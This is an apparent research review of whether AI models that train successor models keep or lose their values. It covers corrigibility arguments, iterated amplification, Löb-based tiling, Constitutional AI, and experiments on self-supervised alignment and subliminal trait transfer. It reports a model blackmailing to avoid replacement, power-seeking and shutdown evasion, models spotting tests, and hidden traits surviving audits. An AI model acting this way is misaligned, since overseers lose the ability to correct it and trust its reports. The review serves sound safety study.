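Much of the optimism about chains of AI systems comes from alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017), he calls an agent corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and keep control of it.

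He grants that an ordinary agent would prefer to build agents that share its own preferences. If those preferences are a distorted version of what its overseers want, the distortion persists, and it may get worse if later agents also fail to pass on their values correctly. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share its overseers' preferences. Even if it understands those preferences only roughly, it knows the overseers would want it to understand them better. It therefore works to improve its understanding, and its successor starts out closer to what the overseers want.

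Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that any agent that starts close enough will move toward the same acceptable outcome. This amounts to claiming that the carry-over factor is below 1. He compares the succession of agents to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep doesn't matter, rather than along a balance beam.

The argument assumes, among other things, that the first model is already disposed to seek correction and that it can predict what its overseers would object to. Christiano thinks such predictions are fairly easy in the cases that matter most. A model doesn't need a deep theory of human values to predict that people would object to being misled or to an off switch that doesn't work, and a more capable model should be better at such predictions.

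The model's reason for cooperating also matters. If it accepts correction only because it believes it shares its overseers' long-term goals, a slight difference in those goals makes them adversaries. And no single round of training can change the model enough to take it out of the basin.

Christiano says that his argument is "not at all formal" and that some small changes could still make an agent stop being corrigible. He also accepts that if a model has to learn corrigibility, the learning can fail on unfamiliar inputs, as any learning can. The misreading model described earlier is a difficult case for his argument, because it would accept correction but doesn't detect its own error. It would stay in the basin only if people kept checking it and pointing out the error.

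### Iterated distillation and amplification

Christiano's best-developed proposal for a chain of this kind is iterated distillation and amplification. Cotra, in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explains it with the example of a personal assistant. A person trains a first assistant to do the job as they would. They then put many copies of it to work, so that one finds a time for a meeting while others order lunch and balance the budget, and the person combines the results. This team is slower and more expensive than a single copy but makes better decisions. A new assistant then learns to reproduce the team's decisions directly, and the person starts again with copies of that one. If $H$ is the person and $A_t$ the assistant after round $t$, then

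$$A_{t+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H, A_t))$$

Every step depends on a premise.

| Step | Premise |
|---|---|
| Train the first assistant | Narrow methods such as imitation can produce a capable assistant without adding aims that the person doesn't have |
| Amplify | A team of well-behaved copies doesn't start pursuing something that no member of it wants |
| Distil | The faster model keeps everything that the person cares about |
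| Repeat | At least some people can keep breaking harder problems into parts that the current copies can handle |

Cotra regards conditions like these as necessary but probably not sufficient, and notes that the scheme relies on capabilities nobody has yet.

A commenter on the post calculates how many people's joint work the model would imitate after each round. Suppose the starting model is useless and the person works with two copies of the current model in each round. If $h_t$ is the number of people after $t$ rounds, then $h_{t+1} = 1 + 2h_t$, so $h_t = 2^t - 1$. After ten rounds, the model imitates a team of 1,023 people, all of them the same person. The person's judgement therefore enters at every level of the work, if distillation loses nothing. The commenter thinks this is safe when the new model imitates the team, but unsafe when it tries to maximise a reward that the team assigns,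 because a learner that maximises a reward can exploit the judge's mistakes, as in the earlier work on iterative RLHF.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, explain that the person can't simply leave, because this scheme has no outside measure of a good answer. The standard comes only from how the person splits up questions and combines the replies, which usually involves value judgements. If the person stops doing that, the model's own judgement becomes the standard. *AI 2027* uses the same name for a process that lacks this source of human values, since amplification there can be just Agent-3 thinking for longer or consulting other AIs. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the amplified team also inspects the model whenever it changes. It notes that the team needn't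 always include an actual human, so whether this extra safeguard is independent of the model depends on the set-up.

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. The model learned to solve them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, even though its training target kept changing. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems.

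This is decent evidence that learning from an amplified copy can be stable. It is very weak evidence about values, because every problem had a correct answer and a hand-written algorithm replaced the person. The algorithm couldn't get tired or make mistakes, and its standard never changed.

### Knowing about an error and wanting to fix it

The basin argument depends on a corrigible agent knowing that its overseers would want its errors fixed. But a disloyal model knows this too, and knowing it doesn't give the model a motive to fix them.

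Christiano's definition includes the motive, so the objection doesn't refute him. But his conclusion does depend on training having produced a model that cares about the overseers' view, rather than one that merely predicts it well. Those two models could give identical answers on every test people run. A developer can write into the spec what a model should aim for when it trains others, but this only helps if the model already cares about following the spec.

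*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* considers an intermediate case, an AI that has a fairly strong desire to be truthful but would ultimately prefer something other than helping its developers. It would answer honestly about any flaw it had noticed but wouldn't look for flaws, so people would have to know what to ask. In a self-training loop, such a model might fill in every evaluation form truthfully but write no tasks that test its own weak points.

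*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) points out that many partially learned goals give an AI an incentive to avoid further changes to its goals. It proposes a way to convert nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates through designated channels, without loss of performance. However, an AI that accepts changes to itself could still build successors that don't. Nayebi (2026) lists "corrigible progeny" as a separate condition for safe shutdown, requiring that any successor an agent builds also respect shutdown commands.

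Even a well-motivated model can fix only the errors it is able to find. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares the problem to building a new kind of cargo ship when the only place to test it is a lake. Lake tests let the builder quickly fix leaks and drag, but they can't show whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. For that, the builder needs a theory of how storms differ from lakes. The storm corresponds to the AI's situation after it has helped run many large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about what it wants. The AI can't predict much better than its developers how it would change under those conditions, so its goodwill is of limited help to them.

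Repairs can also mislead. The easiest way to fix a fault in a trained network is to train it against examples of the bad behaviour. This stops the behaviour, but nobody knows whether it also removes the cause.

The essay concludes that iteration of this sort is "near guaranteed to fail" for very advanced AI. It bases this on imagining, one by one, flaws that could escape every test, a method it calls hard to use without bias. The objection is also weaker for a model that retrains copies of itself for five rounds without becoming more capable, since it faces much the same conditions in round five as in round one. It applies best to chains in which each generation is more capable than the last or has more freedom to act.

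### Why an agent that relies on proof distrusts its equals

Older research asked whether an agent could be *certain* that its successor would keep its goals. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes an agent that builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which build further versions in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to specify agents that would approve such successors, and found that a theorem of mathematical logic was an obstacle to the most straightforward approach.

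Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same $T$. It knows that the successor will take an action $b$ only if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe. To approve the successor without checking every future action itself, it needs to establish, for every $b$,

$$\Box_T\,\text{Safe}(b) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(b)$$

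where $\Box_T$ means "$T$ proves that". In words, whatever $T$ proves safe really is safe. This sounds harmless, and the agent acts as though it were true every time it trusts one of its own proofs.

Löb's theorem rules it out. It states that if $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$", then $T$ also proves $P$. So if $T$ could prove the line above for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. A reliable $T$ therefore can't prove in advance that everything it proves is true, and the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as well as it does.

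An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker logic than its own. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that everything $T_0$ proves is true, and repeat this step to get $T_2$, $T_3$ and so on. An agent using $T_1$ can vouch for a successor using $T_0$. An agent that starts with $T_{10}$ can hand over ten times in this way, but this is a poor basis for self-improvement because each successor has a slightly weaker logic than the last and the chain stops at $T_0$.

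None of this applies directly to language models, which don't need a proof before they act. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't affect agents that reason with probabilities. But avoiding the obstacle doesn't guarantee that such agents would preserve their goals, and Armstrong had no result showing that they would. The paper sketches some basic results of this kind for idealised agents that maximise expected utility, but trained networks are very different from those agents.

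Small risks add up over many handovers for an agent that can't be certain its successors will keep its values. If each handover has a 99% chance of preserving the original values, failures are independent, and nothing repairs them, the chance that the values last through 100 handovers is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Christiano in effect argues that something does repair these failures.

### The case for drift

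Pope, Dudney and Engeler (2023) set out a research agenda on supervising AIs that improve other AIs. They separate improvements to the training algorithm from improvements to the training data, and tentatively judge the latter riskier, mainly because a model gets most of its behaviour from its data. A new dataset could easily make a model kinder or more hostile, while a faster optimiser has no particular tendency to do either. Similarly, they argue that human values have changed mostly through culture and very little through brain evolution. They also thought that the models of 2023 were much closer to automating data work than algorithmic research.

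One example from Pope and colleagues is a model that cleans its successor's training text by removing anything "factually implausible". If the model is slightly biased against some group, it will be a little more likely to judge favourable claims about that group implausible and remove them. The next model learns from the skewed text, becomes more biased, and removes more of these claims from the next batch. Pope and colleagues expect the same loop to amplify any mild preference or belief, including a taste in writing style. They suggest that this may be why ChatGPT 3.5 habitually wrote poetry in only one style.

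They also worry about "semantic drift", in which a model's words stop meaning what they used to mean. They cite reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that made a model's final answers more accurate while its written reasoning came to contain more mistakes. A spec can weaken in this way even if its wording stays the same, if "be honest" comes to require less in each generation. Something similar happens to Agent-3 in *AI 2027* when it learns that a convenient turn of phrase doesn't count as dishonest.

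Pope and colleagues present these mechanisms as risks to study. They also describe a partial remedy, which is to keep mixing earlier data into later training. Researchers at Meta found that 1% of the old data was enough to preserve nearly all of a model's performance on earlier tasks. Values might be harder to preserve, because a change in values may not show up on a benchmark the way a drop in performance does. If a model chooses which old examples to keep, its choices can also become more lopsided over time.

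Some values may also survive the process better than others. *Value drift threat models* treats a trained model as a bundle of separate drives and considers which would remain after many successors. Drives to build tools and acquire power are useful for almost any purpose, so each generation has reason to develop them again even if its predecessor didn't pass them on. Nothing in the environment restores care for people in the same way, at least once the model is too powerful for people to correct. Each successor would have a slightly different idea of what care means, and the differences would accumulate.

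A model might also express different values when it designs a successor than when it does its ordinary work. *Value drift threat models* compares this to people who enjoy all sorts of things but leave fun out when they write moral philosophy. A model could easily do the same when it writes training data about good conduct, perhaps by producing hundreds of careful dilemmas about honesty and hardly any examples of the playfulness that users liked in it. The copy would then learn the spec's explicit principles but miss much of the model's manner.

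The model might notice that its values are changing and see no reason to stop it. People generally regard the abandonment of slavery as moral progress, and a model could see the changes in its own values the same way. It could be right, since some of the changes would be improvements. But the newest model isn't well placed to tell which ones, because the standard it judges by has changed too.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal argue that a model's values would drift because selection pressure is finite. Training and testing can keep a trait stable only if they can detect changes in it, and their ability to do so is limited. Suppose, for example, that a model has 1,000 independent tendencies, that an audit covers 100 of them, and that each has a 1% chance of changing in any generation. Developers repair every change that the audit finds. After 20 generations, the model still passes the audit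 perfectly, but about 164 of the 900 tendencies outside the audit have changed at least once.

That sum assumes independence, which is questionable. Traits in a trained model may well be linked, so that selecting for honesty in tested situations also supports it in untested ones. If so, a modest audit protects far more behavior than it tests. The same links could also spread damage, as in the earlier example of flattery and overconfidence.

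Another reply is that drift would be easy to notice. Post-training is a comparatively small adjustment to a base model, so if repeated rounds damage it, the obvious result is a return to base-model rambling rather than a coherent agent with its own agenda. This is persuasive about random damage, but a self-training loop also selects which answers to train on. A judge that rejects incoherent answers corrects the damage that is easy to see, and the surviving changes leave the model fluent, capable and slightly different in character.

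## Experiments with one round of self-supervision

A model can improve its own behaviour from a written standard alone if it recognises good answers better than it produces them. For example, a model that flatters users by default may still recognise a flattering answer when given a rule against flattery. Training it on the answers it prefers under that rule can then make it flatter less by default. Researchers have tried single rounds of this kind of training since 2022, and it has worked fairly well, although in the early experiments people supplied more than the written standard.

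### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). Their constitution was a list of 16 short principles that they chose fairly informally for research purposes.

The first stage begins with a model that people have trained only to be helpful. When a user asks how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. Asked to identify what is harmful in that answer, it replies that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. It then rewrites the answer to advise against the idea. The model critiques and revises each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time, and a pretrained model learns from the revisions. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers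 were still generally less harmful. In the largest models, skipping the critique made hardly any difference, so the improvement didn't depend on accurate critiques.

The second stage replaced people's rankings of harmful answers with a model's. The newly trained model wrote two answers to a harmful prompt, and a separate model, usually one with no post-training, picked the better one according to a principle. About 183,000 of these comparisons, and 135,000 in which people had judged helpfulness, were used to train a reward model, which then scored answers during reinforcement learning. People therefore still set a large part of the standard through their own comparisons.

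Crowdworkers rated the final assistant as less harmful than assistants trained on human labels, and about as helpful. Some of this advantage probably comes from a change in the raters' standard. The assistants trained on human labels had learned from raters who rewarded evasive refusals, but for the final tests the researchers told raters to prefer answers that explained their objections.

Too much training on the AI-labelled preferences also made the assistant overly harsh, or led it to tell people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most of the provocative prompts. This fits the theoretical result that a judge can push a learner to an extreme even if the judge's own preferences don't change. The researchers noticed the problem in the outputs and reduced it by rewording some of the principles.

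*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as consistent but biased, so it efficiently instils any flaw in its principles. In the one-number model, AI feedback would have less noise and a larger $b$. But the raters' earlier preference for evasive refusals suggests that this description understates human bias, which can be just as consistent.

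### Character training

Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes a variant that the company first used on Claude 3. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, such as a commitment to telling the truth rather than saying what people want to hear. Claude then wrote user messages that would bring out a given trait. Shown the traits, it answered each message several times and ranked its answers by how well they fitted the traits. A reward model learned from those rankings.

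This part of the training used no human ratings, even for helpfulness. Amanda Askell, who worked on the traits at Anthropic, said "it's like Claude's training in its own character" in an interview quoted in RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character*. People still chose the traits and closely checked how each one changed the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's account gives no measurements, so it is hard to know how much this training achieved. The forum post *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* suggests that character training explains why Claude 3 Opus so often stated its motives. The post also quotes a description of Claude 3 Sonnet as less deeply aligned than Opus. Both models belong to the Claude 3 family, so character training can't fully explain the difference.

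Maiya and colleagues published an open version of character training, with measurements. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of their 11 personas. Writing in Interconnects, one of the co-authors contrasts these with Anthropic's earlier constitutions, which were instructions for choosing between two answers. GLM 4.5 Air, a model from another developer, then played each persona. DPO used its answers as the preferred ones and the learner's ordinary answers as the rejected ones.

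Only the next stage used training data that the model generated itself. The partly trained model wrote 10,000 descriptions of itself, including Wikipedia-style biographies, and held 2,000 conversations with itself, then trained on all of this text. A nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight principles that it lived by. The researchers wanted these embellishments because they hoped the model would fill in details of its character that the constitution left out. As a result, the model also trained on some claims about itself that no person had written or approved.

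To test the result, Maiya and colleagues had the original model write the first answer in a conversation and the trained model write the second. They then used a classifier to predict the persona from the second answer. Between the first stage and the self-generated stage, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) rose from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma 3 4B.

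A model can strengthen a character by training on its own text, but the outside teacher had already supplied that character. The averaged results also include a persona that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice, so the method appears to reinforce whatever character the model already has.

The training may also have side effects. Maiya and colleagues report that only the malevolent persona noticeably reduced general capabilities. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with a persona meant to tell people hard truths, and to 47.4 with a loving persona. The other two models' scores changed by three points or less with these personas.

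### How SIGMA scores an answer

SIGMA used no human labels or outside teacher. Zhang and colleagues had a single Qwen 3.6-27B model turn 935 starting scenarios into 7,137 pairs of tasks like the ecology pair. Because the right action differs within each pair, a learner can't do well by always refusing or always complying.

An answer receives two scores:

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{pass}(c_j) \qquad R_{\text{spec}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{pass}(s_k)$$

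Here $c_1, \dots, c_M$ are the criteria for that task and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ are passages of the model spec. The value of $\text{pass}$ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets the criterion or follows the passage, and 0 otherwise. The judge considers the spec's eight principles and three chapter introductions, leaving out any that don't apply. It gives each verdict in a separate call, so one verdict can't influence another. Each call includes the answer but not the reasoning behind it.

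Reinforcement learning multiplies these scores, so the learner can't make up for ignoring the spec by satisfying the criteria, or the other way round. For example, if one answer scores 1 on the criteria and 0 on the whole spec, and another scores 0.5 on both, averaging would give each answer 0.5, but multiplying gives the first 0 and the second 0.25.

Supervised fine-tuning is stricter because it discards every answer that fails any part of the spec. Zhang and colleagues compared the product of the two scores with each score alone, but not with their average, so their results support using both scores more strongly than they support multiplying them.

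### What changed after one round

Neither training method included any data meant to preserve general capabilities. The table gives the main results, and lower is better where marked.

| Test | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment (lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
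| InstrumentalEval (lower is better) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| SycophancyEval | 84.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| XSTest, needless refusals (lower is better) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 91.5 | 92.1 | 88.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 86.8 | 84.7 | 87.0 |

AgentHarm measures how far a model with access to tools carries out harmful requests and how well it completes similar harmless ones. Agentic Misalignment is the test in which an email agent faces replacement. InstrumentalEval tests for power-seeking behaviour, such as evading shutdown, and SycophancyEval measures how often a model's final answer is correct after a user challenges it. Models from other developers graded all of these tests.

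The largest improvement was on Agentic Misalignment, where the original model resorted to blackmail in 92.3% of runs and the fine-tuned model did so in 9.0%. This is impressive because the training tasks only asked the model to describe what it would do, in a single answer, while the test required it to act. The subject was more familiar than the format, though, because one of the three sources of trouble that people had specified was a model tempted to protect its goals or avoid oversight, which is roughly what the test measures.

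Models can also sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. Zhang and colleagues name this as a possible limitation and leave it to future work. If the training made Qwen better at spotting staged dilemmas, some of the improvement might not carry over to real use.

The other gains were smaller. Harm on AgentHarm fell from 22.6 ± 5.0 to 14.8 ± 4.2 after fine-tuning, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. The gain on SycophancyEval was within the margin of error.

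Fine-tuning lowered scores by 3.2 points on GPQA-Diamond and 2.1 on MMLU-Pro, while reinforcement learning lowered them by 3.1 on IFEval. Zhang and colleagues call these capabilities stable, which is reasonable for one round, and some of the loss on GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions, may be noise. A loss of 3.2 points in every generation would total 16 points after five, but they ran only one, so it isn't known whether the losses would add up.

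If the target is zero, about 5% of the original deviation remained on Agentic Misalignment after fine-tuning, 35% on InstrumentalEval and 65% on AgentHarm. These look like carry-over factors well below 1, but we can't tell from one round how much of the remaining deviation is left over from the old behaviour and how much is behaviour the judge accepts. If the judge accepts most of the remaining harm on AgentHarm, further rounds with the same judge wouldn't remove it.

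### How much the elaborate tasks added

Zhang and colleagues got most of the improvement without SIGMA's paired dilemmas. They used a version of Deliberative Alignment, an existing method, in which Qwen wrote simpler prompts, answered them with access to the spec, and then learned to give the same answers without it. The resulting model scored 15.5 for harm on AgentHarm, 11.6 on Agentic Misalignment and 22.4 on InstrumentalEval. On each benchmark, it achieved about nine tenths of the improvement from SIGMA's fine-tuning. It completed fewer harmless tasks than the SIGMA model (71.8 rather than 76.7), although the confidence intervals overlap.

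At least for Qwen, a version of Constitutional AI's first stage worked less well than reading the spec before answering. In this version, Qwen answered without the spec, critiqued its answer against the spec and then revised it. After training on the revisions, it scored 35.3 on Agentic Misalignment and 50.0 on InstrumentalEval.

Qwen trained on STAR-1, a set of safety examples built with supervision from two other developers' models, scored 27.2 on Agentic Misalignment, much worse than SIGMA's 3.8. This doesn't show that self-supervision is better than outside supervision, because STAR-1 supplied only about 1,900 examples and used different prompts. None of the experiments made a fair comparison, which would keep SIGMA's tasks and change only the judge, using either people or an unrelated model instead.

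### Removing one part at a time

When the reinforcement learning used only the spec score, the AgentHarm harm score was 26.7, no better than the original model's, and InstrumentalEval fell only to 43.4. General principles may be too easy to satisfy. In a pilot test with the simpler prompts, every answer that Qwen wrote with the spec in view already passed Qwen's own spec check, and a check that every answer passes provides no training signal.

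Using only the rubric score reduced the harm score on AgentHarm to 16.1 but did little to improve results on Agentic Misalignment. The specific criteria and the general principles therefore seem to correct different faults.

Another test removed the self-checking. Normally, the model revises each pair of tasks until it passes all the checks. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained on the first correctly formatted draft of each pair, the Agentic Misalignment score after reinforcement learning was 20.3, compared with 9.0 with the checks. The whole increase came from the blackmail scenario, where the rate rose from 26.7% to 61.0%. The harm score on AgentHarm was slightly lower without the checks, at 14.4.

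Even so, this is decent evidence that a model can improve its own work by reviewing it, without outside information. The checks probably remove slips, such as a sample answer that fails its own criteria, but not consistent misreadings of the spec.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained models with thinking (the reasoning they write before answering) switched off. The fine-tuned model's Agentic Misalignment score worsened from 3.8 to 38.4, and the reinforcement-learning model's from 9.0 to 32.5. Both still did far better than the original model, which scored 84.0 without thinking. So some of the new behaviour had become automatic, but much of it depended on the model reasoning first.

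In one example, the two training methods also produced different reasoning. The fine-tuned model cited sections of the spec by label and repeated their text from memory, since the spec wasn't in its prompt. The reinforcement-learning model reached the same conclusion without mentioning the spec. If people later revised the spec, a model that recites it from memory might carry the old wording into its successor's training data.

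Adding more data of the same kind made little difference. Fine-tuning on tasks from one attempt per starting scenario lowered the Agentic Misalignment score to 9.8. Using two attempts lowered it to 1.1, and using all eight lowered it to 3.8. InstrumentalEval stayed between 17 and 20 throughout. The model had probably already learned most of what the spec required and needed only a little fine-tuning to act on it.

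### Five versions of the spec

The spec was the main human contribution. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude and a spec from earlier research, then used supervised fine-tuning to compare it with four variants.

| Version | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Values-based | Principles with the reasons for them | Large reduction in misalignment, with performance on harmless tasks preserved |
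| Rules-based | The same principles with detailed rules | Roughly the same |
| Titles only | The names of the principles | Smaller reduction in misalignment |
| Safety-only | No chapter on helpfulness | Largest reduction, but the harmless-task score on AgentHarm fell from 76.6 to 66.8 |
| Helpful-only | Only the chapter on helpfulness | Little effect on AgentHarm harm or InstrumentalEval, and the weakest result on Agentic Misalignment |

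The values-based version explains, for instance, that current models may have picked up flawed values without knowing it, so a model that cares about doing right should want people to be able to correct it. The rules-based version has instructions such as not sending external messages without explicit authorisation for each recipient. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detailed explanations help. But the two versions did about equally well, so the comparison is better evidence that detail helps than that explaining values does.

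The model used the variants only to write and select its training answers. The tasks and criteria were the same for every variant and came from the full spec, so the comparison may understate the effect of wording in a loop where a changed spec would also shape the tasks.

In the safety-only case, scores on harmless tasks fell by about ten points even though the criteria still rewarded useful help. Researchers could see the loss because an outside benchmark measured it. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could similarly reinforce flawed or narrow values in a spec, and no existing benchmark would measure some of those flaws. In their experiments the spec stayed fixed during training, whereas other researchers have let models rewrite their own principles.

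Under one clause of the full spec, a model shouldn't influence its own training in ways that the people responsible for it haven't approved. This clause would matter more in a second round, when a model trained on the spec would write its successor's training data. None of the tests put the trained models in that position, so it is unknown whether the clause made them more trustworthy as supervisors.

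## Experiments on traits passed through training data

A model can pass a trait to its copy through training data that never mention the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Later experiments repeated such training over many generations, some with data that never mentioned the trait and others with data that showed it openly. Traits usually faded or stayed about as strong, but one form of preference training reliably strengthened some of them.

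### Subliminal learning

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who gave a teacher model a preference, for example for owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A filter removed the 23% to 38% of answers that were in the wrong format. They then trained a student, which started from the same model as the teacher, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Although these contained only numbers, the student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Traits could also pass through computer code and written reasoning.

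Vo and colleagues adapted the procedure for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In their first step, they fine-tuned three teachers on 90 examples each, after which the teachers mentioned owls whenever asked to choose an animal. Students trained on those teachers' numbers mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers, compared with none of 300 answers from the original model.

### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved mathematically that a small enough step toward imitating the teacher can't move the student away from what the teacher learned, provided the two start from the same weights. This holds whatever the training data are about.

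A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose a small training step changed the teacher's weights by $\delta$, while the student still has the original weights. On the student's training prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first update is about $\eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this update and the teacher's change is

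$$\delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\delta) = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. The choice of prompts affects only the size of the overlap. Intuitively, the same weights produce both the numbers and the preference for certain animals, so a student that adjusts them to match the numbers also shifts its preference a little. In a student with different weights, the adjustments that reproduce the numbers may be unrelated to any preference for owls.

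The theorem covers only a small step, and it doesn't guarantee enough overlap to show up in behaviour. It also concerns teachers whose weights have changed, whereas many experiments gave the teacher its preference through a system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation). *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises later research on prompted teachers, which found that a system prompt has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Most of the signal comes from a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Excluding those tokens from training mostly prevents the transfer.

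### When a copy has something to learn

If supervisor and learner have identical weights and identical instructions, $\delta$ is zero and nothing can pass between them in this way. In SIGMA, for example, the two differed because only the supervisor read the model spec. In a chain with reset, a fifth-generation supervisor has different weights from the original model it trains. Any changes from the supervisor's earlier training, including unintended ones, can then leave traces in the data.

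Reviewing the data probably wouldn't reveal those traces. SIGMA's checks compare the content of tasks and answers with written criteria, and a preference spread over thousands of small word choices doesn't violate any criterion. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing prevention methods require the developer to know which trait might be passed on. One method adds the prompt that produced the trait to the training examples. People who write examples can pass on their habits too, but not through shared weights.

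### How close the match has to be

Other researchers have confirmed the basic result. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that it reproduces reliably in some models but doesn't occur in all, and that its strength depends on the trait and the task. Transfer between different models is much weaker, at least when the training data consists of numbers. When *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested the transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in both directions, the largest increase was from 11.9% to 13.2%, and several preferences became rarer.

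*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied the match between teacher and student in finer steps. It used versions of Pythia-160M, a very small base model, that differed in their random initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The table counts students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did.

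| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. Tang and colleagues found, however, that it gave no consistent advantage in on-policy distillation, which developers increasingly use in post-training. In this method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. Preferences passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher from a different model transmitted more than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

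These probabilities give the student more direct information than numbers do, since the teacher can raise the probability of "bear" even where the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation, transfer fell sharply. Some remained between copies of the same model, but almost none from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model. So choosing an unrelated teacher may be a decent precaution when the student trains on written examples, but a poor one when it trains on the teacher's probabilities.

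*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which compared 30 colour preferences in a Qwen model, found that a student can also pick up traits similar to its teacher's. An audit that tests only for the teacher's known trait would miss these. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a teacher turns preferences into numbers in an almost arbitrary way, so a liking for tigers needn't leave traces that resemble those of a liking for lions.

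Almost all of this evidence concerns harmless preferences for animals or colours. It shows that a model can pass on traits through training data and that its copies are especially susceptible, but not how much of its honesty or judgement they would pick up this way.

### Ten generations of number sequences

Vo and colleagues ran their three chains for ten generations with reset. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth.

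In the one-number model, the carry-over factor was 0.56 in the first step. It averaged about 0.86 per generation from the first generation to the fifth, and 0.93 from the fifth to the tenth. The trait never grew, but it faded more and more slowly. Had the factor stayed at 0.86, the trait would have fallen to about 14% by the tenth generation. Ten generations are too few to tell whether such a trait eventually disappears. A gradual return to the original model's preferences would fit the theory of convergence on a prior.

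The researchers also measured how far each student's internal activations had moved in the direction typical of owl-loving teachers. At the layer the researchers mainly used, the shift in the tenth generation was still 57.5% as large as in the teachers. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt, which all the students had trained with, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but the shift persisted. Adding that shift to the original model, also without the prompt, made it mention owls in up to 19% of answers. An auditor who tested the students only without the prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

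These chains were favourable cases, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for their high output of usable numbers. Among eight teachers that mentioned owls equally often, the share of outputs that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Some of the other teachers wrote mostly text, so little of their output remained after filtering for students to learn from.

### Seven traits and three kinds of training

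When a model trains a copy of itself, its character is usually visible in the training data. Roe and colleagues tested whether a visible trait would grow stronger over generations. They gave each starting model one of seven traits: bliss (a mystical, gushing tone), superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment, for which they used risky financial advice. Each model then generated training data for the next generation.

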